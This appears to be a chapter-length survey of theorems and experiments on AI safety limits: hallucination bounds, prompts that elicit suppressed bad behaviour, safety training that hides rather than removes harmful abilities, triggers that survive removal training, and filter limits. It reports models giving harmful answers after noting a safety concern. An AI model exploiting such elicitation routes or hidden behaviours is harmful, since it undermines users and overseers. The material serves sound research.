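Even with a small C × R, the result would only limit the probability that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor. It would not guarantee that every answer is correct, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors or mistakes caused by missing data. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software update, the Predictor would estimate its likely consequences,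 and explicit safety rules would determine whether the installation could proceed, needed human approval or had to stop.

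## Whether a language model must sometimes state falsehoods

If the pharmacy's chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing from checked replies, it may hallucinate, that is, produce a plausible but false statement. Several researchers argue that every language model must sometimes do this. Unlike Rice's theorem, their arguments are meant to show that false answers actually occur.

People often cite two proofs together, although they have little in common. The first constructs a truth that contradicts every model on a list. It applies to almost any model but gives no error rate. The second calculates how often a model will make things up when its training text leaves facts out, but it covers only certain models and certain kinds of fact.

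### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a trained model as a program that always stops and gives exactly one answer to each prompt. It defines a "ground truth" as a function that assigns one correct answer to every prompt, and a hallucinating model as one whose answer differs from the ground truth on at least one prompt.

Their proof uses the diagonal method, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models and a list of questions. In this small example, all the answers are numbers.

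| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | **0** | 3 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | **3** |
| Truth A | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Truth B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Truth A adds one to each number on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong on Question 1, Model 2 on Question 2, and so on. Truth B gives Question n the smallest number that none of the first n models gave. For Question 3, the first three models answered 1, 5 and 0, so the truth is 2. Under Truth B, Model 1 is wrong on every question, Model 2 on every question from the second onwards, and Model 3 from the third onwards. If the lists of models and questions continue forever, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

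More training doesn't help, because the list can include every model at every stage of its training. The proof works for any list a computer program can generate. One such list contains all polynomial-time programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group.

No program can list all the programs that always stop, so the proof for computable models in general uses a separate set of correct answers for each model. This set is easy to construct for a finished model, because defining each correct answer as the model's own answer plus one makes the model wrong every time.

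The theorem therefore shows that for every model there is some possible truth on which it errs, but not that every model errs on the actual truth. Similarly, anyone can write an answer key that marks all of a student's answers wrong, but the resulting score doesn't measure what the student knows. Actual facts, such as the safe dose of ibuprofen, don't depend on a chatbot's answers in the way that such a key depends on the student's.

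Xu and colleagues reach their conclusion about real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. The argument is most convincing for questions that take too much computation. A model cannot list every string of n letters made from a and b when n is large, because there are 2^n of them. No polynomial-time program can correctly decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, a simple theory of addition. Their list of difficult problems also includes some that are out of reach only if P and NP differ, which is an open question. A model that always tries to answer such questions will make errors, but it could decline instead.

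The theorem also has a consequence for learning. Suppose a model learns the order of a set of items by seeing pairs compared, and someone then asks it to compare two new items. Whichever answer it gives, some ordering fits all the earlier comparisons and makes that answer wrong. So no training method works whatever the truth is, and a successful one must rely on regularities in the actual world.

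Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real prompts have limited length, so there are finitely many and a model could in theory memorise all the answers. He also objects to requiring a single correct answer, because people can express the same fact in many ways and "I don't know" is not a false statement. Xu and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

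### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the diagonal result and then argue that it has no practical importance. They construct a single truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this truth, because that program would be a model that makes no errors.

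But infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all messages are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. Infinitely many possible messages have more than 20 words, but together they make up only about one message in a million. A model that is wrong on all of them and right on the rest is not perfectly reliable, but its statistical reliability is very high.

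Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are, if it has enough correct training examples from the same distribution as the prompts people will send. The method in their proof is rote memorisation. The resulting program stores each training prompt with its answer, gives that answer when the prompt comes up again, and returns an empty reply to any other prompt. With enough examples, it has stored nearly every prompt that people send.

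The amount of data it needs is enormous. If the alphabet has a characters and very few messages are longer than n characters, a sufficient number of examples is

m = (2k/ε) ln(k/ε), where k = a^(n+1)

Here ε is both the permitted error rate and the permitted chance that training produces a model that exceeds that rate. If the alphabet has 27 characters (26 letters and a space), only 0.5 per cent of messages have more than 20 characters, and ε is 1 per cent, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10^34 examples. By comparison, the K2 Team trained its models on at most about 22 trillion tokens, or 2.2 × 10^13.

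Suzuki and colleagues also prove that if nothing is known about the truth, the data that any training method needs grows exponentially with message length in the worst case. They point out that real language has regularities that should greatly reduce this requirement, but nobody has stated those regularities precisely enough to prove by how much.

Their reply shows that infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors, but it doesn't show that a practical amount of training will make errors rare. If the pharmacy's model often states falsehoods, the diagonal argument doesn't explain why, and the cause must lie in the data, the training or the model's design.

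### Facts that the training text leaves out

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) identifies one such cause. The paper considers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday" is arbitrary, whereas 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule. The paper assumes ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors and the world does not change.

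Even a huge training text leaves out many arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text contains ten statements about birthdays: five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and one each gives the birthdays of two local pharmacists. Two of the ten statements occur exactly once, so the method estimates a 20 per cent chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be one that the text did not contain. The estimate is crude for ten statements but becomes accurate for large collections.

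The argument then has three steps:

1. If 20 per cent of statements in ordinary language give facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model also produces statements missing from that text about 20 per cent of the time. Calibrated means here that the probabilities the model gives to groups of statements match how often those statements occur.
2. The training text offers no way to tell which of the missing statements are true.
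3. Far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that 20 per cent will be false.

With at least 99 per cent probability over the choice of training text, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is at most M, so in general nobody can prove a much higher minimum. This model repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise makes up new statements at random.

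The bound does not imply that a model must be wrong about arithmetic, or about facts that the training text repeats many times, such as the recommended dose of a common painkiller. It concerns facts that may appear in only one document, such as the Sunday opening hours of one pharmacy. It mostly doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination, because publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that those errors may come from a model's limited capacity, and they explicitly warn against reading their result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

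### Judging a statement and producing one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the argument to errors of any kind. They compare producing text with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test contains equal numbers of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn at random from E. Anyone can use a base model to take this test by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. The two tasks are then related by

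err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model produces an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that it labels wrongly in the test (iiv stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

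In the proof, 2·err_iiv is the share of valid statements labelled invalid plus the share of errors labelled valid, because the test is half valid statements and half errors. Each error labelled valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces such errors at least as often as their share of E. The share of valid statements labelled invalid is the training distribution's total probability below the threshold, which is within δ of the model's. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's total, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest. Adding the bounds on the two shares and rearranging gives the inequality.

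Kalai and colleagues illustrate the inequality with birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold for a question about one person is 1/364. If a base model has learned nothing about someone's birthday, it may give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold. The model then labels every date invalid, including the correct one. Suppose 20 per cent of birthday questions are about such people. The model mislabels 20 per cent of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10 per cent. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least about 20 per cent, minus the small corrections. Direct calculation gives about the same rate, because a random date is wrong 364 times in 365.

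Nobody knows which people the training text leaves out, so the share of birthdays that appear exactly once is used to estimate how many are missing. If that share is 20 per cent and there are a billion training examples, the published theorem gives a minimum error rate of about 19 per cent, less δ. The model may still get right the birthdays that appear once, since they are counted to estimate how many others never appear.

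The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would lower its loss, so gradient descent should remove most of the difference. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

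The inequality also covers errors that are not caused by missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so if the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a better kind of model would. Kalai and colleagues found a similar difference between two DeepSeek models in 2025. When asked how many times D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

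### What fine-tuning can change

The statistical proof applies to base models and mainly assumes that the model is calibrated. Fine-tuning can break this assumption because reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions of text. For example, a fine-tuned model can learn to give almost no probability to dates for people its training data doesn't cover. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

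Arbitrary facts have no pattern for a model to learn through fine-tuning, and the Llama model trained on genetics codes rarely gave correct answers about codes left out of its training data. A developer can add missing facts to the training data or let the model look them up, but must supply each one. Kalai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new facts lowered the hallucination rate at first and later raised it.

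Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether the quantities in the bound matter in practice. They trained simple models that predict each item from the one before. The training data was 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They changed how often facts were repeated to vary the share of facts that appeared exactly once. As this share rose from zero to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50 per cent. The rate stayed well below the share, which the bound permits because miscalibration rose too.

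Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by training them again on a small part of the data, in some cases only 5 per cent. This makes a model overconfident about the repeated statements and leaves less probability for invented ones. It reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. They also fine-tuned modern language models on short biographies and again found more hallucination when more facts appeared only once. These results support the proof's explanation of why models hallucinate, and they show that developers can reduce false statements by making models less calibrated.

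### New statements and the breadth of a model

Giving up calibration may not be enough if the model still makes new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, a paper from May 2026, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement missing from its training data. They keep two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala, that true statements are rare and that the training data makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

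hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

In this formula, δ is the chance that the bound fails, not a measure of miscalibration. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and δ is 1 per cent, then with at least 99 per cent probability, at least 99.99 per cent of the model's new output is false. The result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and the bound does not weaken as the training text grows. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucinating only if it never produces anything new.

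The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption. Under that assumption, nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more plausible than another, so a model cannot learn from patterns. This is reasonable for statements about strangers' lunches but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and correctly state a sum that no one has written down before. The theorem therefore does not show that most new sentences from a language model are false.

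Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often their simple models produced text missing from the training data, the more often people and language models judged that the output was not a review. The experiment tested whether text looked like a review, not whether it was true, so it is weak evidence about factual errors. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

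Related theorems describe a trade-off between validity (producing no invalid outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid ones). In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a game in which a learner sees valid examples from an unknown language, one at a time, and has to produce new valid ones without having its mistakes corrected. E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that in general such a learner cannot work out which language it is seeing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which all its new outputs are valid. Later work by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues examined how much breadth it must give up to do so. Kalai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

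Suppose a learner's valid outputs are either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some unknown lower limit upwards. The learner has seen 3, −2, 7 and −5. It can safely produce 8, 9, 10 and so on, because these are valid in every case. If it produces −6, it may be wrong, since the limit could be −5. If it never goes below the lowest number it has seen and there is no limit, it leaves out infinitely many valid numbers. Later examples may include lower numbers, but they can never show that there is no limit.

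If someone told the learner that −6 was invalid, it could infer that the limit was −5. During fine-tuning, people or automatic checkers often provide such corrections by marking answers as wrong. Theorems that assume the learner sees only valid examples therefore apply more directly to pretraining than to a finished chatbot.

### When the future differs from the past

Bowen Xu argues that hallucination is inevitable for a different reason. Any useful model has to generalise from past examples to new cases, and in an open world, where new situations and tasks keep appearing, the new cases may not follow the old pattern. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which has been fed every morning and so expects to be fed on the day the farmer kills it.

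He distinguishes errors about facts in the training data, which developers can in principle correct, from errors of generalisation, which he considers unavoidable. Adding a second model to detect false statements doesn't remove the problem, because the detector must also generalise to new cases. He treats outdated knowledge as a separate kind of error. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a medicine after the pharmacy's model has finished training, the model may give customers the old limit. He doesn't count this as a hallucination, although the answer is false.

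This argument supports the unverifiability claim better than the impossibility claim. If nothing guarantees that the future will resemble the past, nobody can guarantee that a model will generalise correctly, but the model may still never make a mistake. A turkey that the farmer keeps as a pet is right every morning, although it has no better evidence than the others. To show that errors must occur, we also have to assume that the world will produce cases that break the patterns the model has learned. This is very plausible for a model that answers millions of varied questions over several years, but it is an empirical prediction rather than a theorem.

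### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid all these errors by declining to answer. If it responds "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training text, it gives no false dates for them, and the birthday bound no longer applies. It also becomes miscalibrated as a model of ordinary text, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. In the birthday example, a model that declined only for the people missing from its training text would answer the other 80 per cent of questions and make no errors.

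Real models are imperfect at recognising whether they know an answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Other studies they cite found that a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer is correct, so better training could make more use of it. But as long as that information is imperfect, a model that declines often enough to avoid nearly all errors will also decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

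Declining every new question would reduce a model's usefulness far more. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system whose records include 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x. If it answered "I don't know" to 1 × 2 because that exact question was missing from its records, it would be no better than a database search.

A model can also give a partial answer. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but none about how the talks ended. An answer that states both of these things is true and more useful than a refusal, though a customer may prefer an invented answer that describes an agreement with a precise tariff cut.

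Karpowicz proves that under certain conditions a model cannot combine the knowledge of its internal components in a way that meets four requirements at once: reporting the knowledge truthfully, adding no confidence beyond what the components supply, using every relevant component and giving the best available answer. The conditions include cases where components compete over the same fact or disagree about the next token. Karpowicz explains that this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail. The result also doesn't prove that models must state falsehoods, because the excess confidence it describes can accompany a correct answer, and its size depends on how one divides the model into components.

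Developers also have a practical reason to train models that guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 30, one answers "I don't know" while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70, even though 24 of the guesses are false. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

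They propose changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guesser in the example would score 76 − 24 = 52 and the honest model would still score 70. Stating the threshold in the question matters because a model can then adjust to it, guessing freely in a quiz and declining more often when errors are costly.

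Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, because under ordinary grading a model still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing useful. The pharmacy could set the threshold according to the harm a wrong answer might do. For questions about whether two medicines are safe together, it might choose t = 0.99, so that one wrong answer would cancel out 99 correct ones.

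## Whether a model that adapts to its prompt can be safe on every prompt

A pharmacy can train its chatbot to decline questions about doses, but to be perfectly reliable the chatbot must decline them no matter how the customer writes the prompt. Many researchers doubt that training can achieve this. Fine-tuning makes unwanted behaviour rare, but much of what the base model could do remains in the weights. A language model also adapts its answers to its prompt, so some prompts may make the rare behaviour likely again. If this is true of every useful model, each one fails on some prompt, even if it rarely fails in ordinary use.

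### A model as a mixture of two parts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a theorem. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and concerns the average score of a model's next sentence after a given prompt. For the pharmacy, a sentence that gives a dose could score −1 and any other sentence +1. The theorem treats the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

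P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything.
- β measures how distinguishable the parts are. Sentences typical of the ill-behaved part are more probable under it than under the well-behaved part, and β is a lower limit on the average difference in log probability per sentence. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72.
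- γ is a negative number that measures how bad the ill-behaved part is. Its average score is γ or lower after every possible prompt.

If α is above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. A prompt with this many sentences is long enough:

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, explains why α appears only through its logarithm. The text of the prompt changes the odds between the two parts:

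new odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt favours the ill-behaved part by one nat.

| Sentences read | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 7 | 0.11% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 21 | 99.9% |

The odds become roughly even after 14 sentences, because e^14 is about 1.2 million. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, about seven more sentences would make the odds even again. A developer can therefore make a behaviour extremely rare and still add little to the length of the prompt needed to produce it.

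### Whether real models fit the theorem

Wolf and colleagues point out that anyone can describe a language model as a mixture, because its training text came from many sources, some better behaved than others. But the theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to stay bad after every prompt, and the two parts to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes.

A model can lack such a part even if it sometimes misbehaves. Suppose a chatbot gives a dose in one reply in a million, whatever came before, so that no prompt can raise the probability. For γ to be negative, an ill-behaved part would have to give a dose more than half the time after any text. In a mixture, the whole model must produce any given text at least α times as often as the ill-behaved part does. One reply with a dose therefore limits α to two in a million, two in a row limit it to four in a trillion, and three in a row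 to eight in 10^18. The limit keeps shrinking towards zero as the run gets longer, so α must be 0. A small chance of bad behaviour therefore does not imply that some prompt will make it likely. The behaviour also has to become more probable as the context changes.

Real models depend on context in this way, at least for some behaviours. Wolf and colleagues tested the agreeableness of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. Nobody can extract the model's ill-behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. As the chat model was given more text typical of the stand-in, its answers became more like the stand-in's, and about three sentences were enough to make them similar. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. This fits the theorem, but it concerns a fairly harmless trait in an old model. Steering experiments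 also support the idea that models contain broad character traits, though these vary with the training data more than a single ill-behaved part would.

The value of β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable, and so easier to bring out. If fine-tuning reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed for even odds of bad behaviour would fall from about seven to about three, even though the behaviour started out a thousand times rarer.

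Software can make a behaviour's probability exactly zero, as constrained decoding does for forbidden formats, but only if an exact rule describes the behaviour. Training alone cannot do this, because the softmax gives every token some probability. But α can be zero even when the behaviour's probability is not, as with the chatbot that has a constant failure rate. Training would have to make the behaviour both rare and insensitive to context, and the theorem does not rule this out.

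Real models also read a limited amount of text, and if a prompt can hold at most N sentences, the ill-behaved part stays in the minority as long as α is below about e^(−βN). With β = 1 and a limit of five sentences, a starting weight of one in a million could grow to only about one in 6,700. With a limit of 1,000 sentences, α would have to be below about 10^−434 to keep the ill-behaved part in the minority. The pharmacy could therefore gain some safety by accepting only short messages, but perhaps not much, because the estimates of β for Llama models ranged from 5 to 20.

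Checks outside the model change the problem more. Wolf and colleagues prove that choosing the best of n replies is not enough, because it lengthens the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour by only ln(n)/β sentences, or about seven for 1,000 replies if β is 1. This check fails when every candidate is bad. A filter that can withhold all of them avoids this problem, but it can make errors of its own. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that, across several filter designs and model families, filters with larger computing budgets let through fewer harmful outputs on adversarial prompts, but none eliminated them. The paper treats the remaining rates as evidence about the tested settings, not as a minimum for every possible safeguard, and it does not claim that alignment is impossible.

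Even where the theorem applies, we can infer little about ordinary use from the existence of a bad prompt. Under Bayes' rule, a prompt can lower the weight of the ill-behaved part as well as raise it. If a customer writes ten ordinary sentences, each favouring the well-behaved part by one nat, the weight of the ill-behaved part falls from one in a million to about one in 22 billion. A model that is not perfectly reliable can therefore still have very high statistical reliability with the pharmacy's customers.

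A low failure rate gives less protection against people who deliberately look for failures. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) compares them to attackers who keep guessing a password. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attempts are independent, 3,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Whether training removes a behaviour or hides it

The argument depends on fine-tuning leaving the unwanted behaviour somewhere in the model. One way to test this is to measure how much further training it takes to bring the behaviour back. If a few examples are enough, the fine-tuning only hid the behaviour. If it takes as much training as teaching the behaviour to a similar model that never had it, the fine-tuning probably removed it.

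Most of the evidence so far suggests that safety training hides harmful abilities rather than removing them. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) cites research in which safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers and only slightly changed the abilities learned in pretraining. It also cites studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, restored harmful behaviour. The rise in unsafe answers that Fraser and colleagues measured after harmless fine-tuning fits this account.

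Spelda and Stritecky cite another example, from 2024, in which behaviour tied to a trigger survived training meant to remove it. By contrast, training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues had measured in GPT-4o. But a low rate of misaligned answers to test questions could mean that the training either removed the misalignment or hid it well.

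A more recent method, PEARL, aims to make suppression last. It trains a model to behave well from starting points that an automatic judge selects from recorded misbehaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests it on models from two families, some trained to misbehave in response to a narrow trigger and others more broadly. The recorded misbehaviour came from only one such model, so it covered only the kinds of failure that model happened to show. The judge may also miss subtle failures. Such training might remove a known behaviour, but it gives less assurance about behaviour that nobody has recorded.

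It also matters whether developers want to remove a tendency or the knowledge behind it. A model with no knowledge of doses cannot reveal one from memory, but it also cannot recognise that answering "Yes" would confirm a dangerous one or that a customer is describing an overdose. Millière objects to erasing dangerous knowledge in general, because much of it has good uses and a model often needs it to identify harmful requests. The pharmacy therefore probably wants its chatbot to keep its knowledge of doses but never state one.

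### Learning from the prompt

Language models are useful partly because they can learn a task from the prompt. Given a few English sentences with French translations, a model can translate the next sentence in the same style, although its weights do not change. This is in-context learning. In his 2023 paper, Millière argues that the same ability makes models vulnerable:

1. Research on small models suggests that in-context learning works somewhat like gradient descent, carried out inside the network while it reads.
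2. A prompt may therefore act like temporary fine-tuning.
3. Real fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly. In one study he cites, 100 harmful examples produced violations more than 99 per cent of the time.
4. So a prompt may undo safety training for the length of a conversation, and developers cannot prevent this without making the model much less useful.

The comparison with gradient descent comes mostly from simplified models, and Millière presents parts of his explanation as hypotheses. The last step also doesn't follow from the others, because a model that can learn many tasks from a prompt may not be able to learn every behaviour from one. It might adapt to a customer's language, level of detail and preferred units without changing its rule about doses. The argument gives a reason to expect such selective learning to be difficult, but doesn't prove it impossible.

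People seem to learn selectively in this way. A new pharmacist adapts to each customer but still refuses to hand over a prescription medicine without a prescription. People also often face norms that conflict, such as helping a colleague and protecting confidential data. Millière (2025) argues that people resist manipulation better than language models because people can stop and consider which norm matters more in the situation. In his view, models follow whichever trained tendency the wording of the prompt activates most strongly.

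People fail too, especially when they are hurried, stressed or overworked. Millière replies that training helps, and that officials who handle very sensitive information are remarkably hard to manipulate. The comparison with people is evidence that an adaptable agent can be highly reliable, but not that it can be perfectly reliable. It also weakens his earlier argument, because if deliberation protects people, who also learn from context, then learning from context does not make failure inevitable, and models may only lack a good enough way to deliberate.

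The first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave mixed evidence on this. Millière found that DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave a harmful answer anyway. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains models to reason about written safety rules. It reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals in o1, but the model still failed to resist 28 per cent of attacks in one demanding test. Both models are old, so these results do not describe current systems, but they show that a model can write out a relevant rule and still not follow it.

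### Predicting the number of mistakes

Spelda and Stritecky approach the problem by asking how difficult prediction is. They use a theory of online learning, in which a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. The learner's mistake bound is the largest number of errors it can make before it has learned the rule behind the answers.

Suppose a medicine has a minimum age from one to eight, and a learner must judge whether children of various ages may take it. An opponent can start by asking about age four. Whichever answer the learner gives, four of the eight possible limits make it wrong, so the opponent can count it as a mistake and keep those four. Splitting the four in half, and then the remaining two, forces two more mistakes, for a total of three. A learner that always sides with the majority of the remaining limits never makes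 more than three. The Littlestone dimension of a set of possible rules is the smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee, which is three in this example.

Spelda and Stritecky treat each safe response as a rule about which tokens belong in it, and the model as a learner trying to reproduce the safest response. The lowest limit the learner can guarantee on its number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017) proves that, under an assumption about 3-SAT, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate this dimension to within a certain constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that a model's alignment can be unpredictable. They add that attackers who do not know the safe responses face the same difficulty, a situation they call "safety symmetry". Unpredictability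 could then also make deliberate misuse harder.

The proof assumes the randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has since refuted both that version and the ordinary one with a deterministic algorithm, and its proof is formalised in Lean. This does not make the Littlestone dimension easy to estimate. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is no better than exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

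The estimate may also be hard under a different assumption. In *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (2022), Manurangsi obtained similar results from the Planted Clique Hypothesis, which states that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a fairly large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Fast 3-SAT algorithms of the kind found in 2026 do not refute this hypothesis, so it can support the claim of inapproximability instead.

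The argument linking the Littlestone dimension to safety is weaker than the mathematics behind the dimension. The dimension measures the worst-case number of mistakes for the best possible learner, not how often a particular trained model misbehaves. Some of those mistakes may also be harmless. In one of the few examples they tested, Spelda and Stritecky counted GPT-4o's response as safe even though it differed from the preferred one. Developers can estimate how often a behaviour occurs by sampling replies, without calculating the dimension. The result therefore gives limited support to the claim that safety cannot be verified and none to the claim that it is impossible, since a model may make no mistakes even if nobody can calculate its mistake bound.

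### Advice that helps both sides

Some failures would remain even if a model followed its training perfectly. A parent deciding which medicines to lock away may ask a pharmacy's chatbot which ones are most dangerous to a small child, and someone who wants to cause harm may ask the same question. If the chatbot cannot tell these people apart, it has to give them the same answer.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, studied this problem in October 2026 with games in which a defender's gain is always an attacker's loss. An AI with unlimited computing power gives public advice. They proved that three conditions cannot all hold:

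- In every game, the advice lets the defender calculate her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker calculate his.
- Both players receive the same advice, and the AI cannot tell which of them is asking.

A small game illustrates the reasoning. A guard can protect one of two storerooms, A or B, and a thief can enter one. The loss from an unguarded theft is 3 from A and 1 from B. The guard's best strategy is to protect A three-quarters of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.75 whichever room the thief chooses. Because this strategy sometimes protects each room, the thief's best strategy must make the expected loss the same whichever room is guarded. If he enters A with probability q, this requires 1 − q = 3q, so q is one quarter.

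A thief could solve such a small game without advice. In large games, finding the defender's strategy from scratch is much harder, but an attacker who already has it can find his own strategy by solving linear equations. The proof assumes that the attacker can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve. The trade-off comes from the advice only if solving the whole game is harder than solving the equations. Most researchers believe it is, but nobody has proved it.

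Under the theorem, a useful model can still obey some safety rules. The pharmacy's chatbot, for example, can obey "never give a dose" by refusing everyone, including honest parents. But under these conditions, no amount of training can make a model meet a specification that demands both full help for every defender and some protection against attackers.

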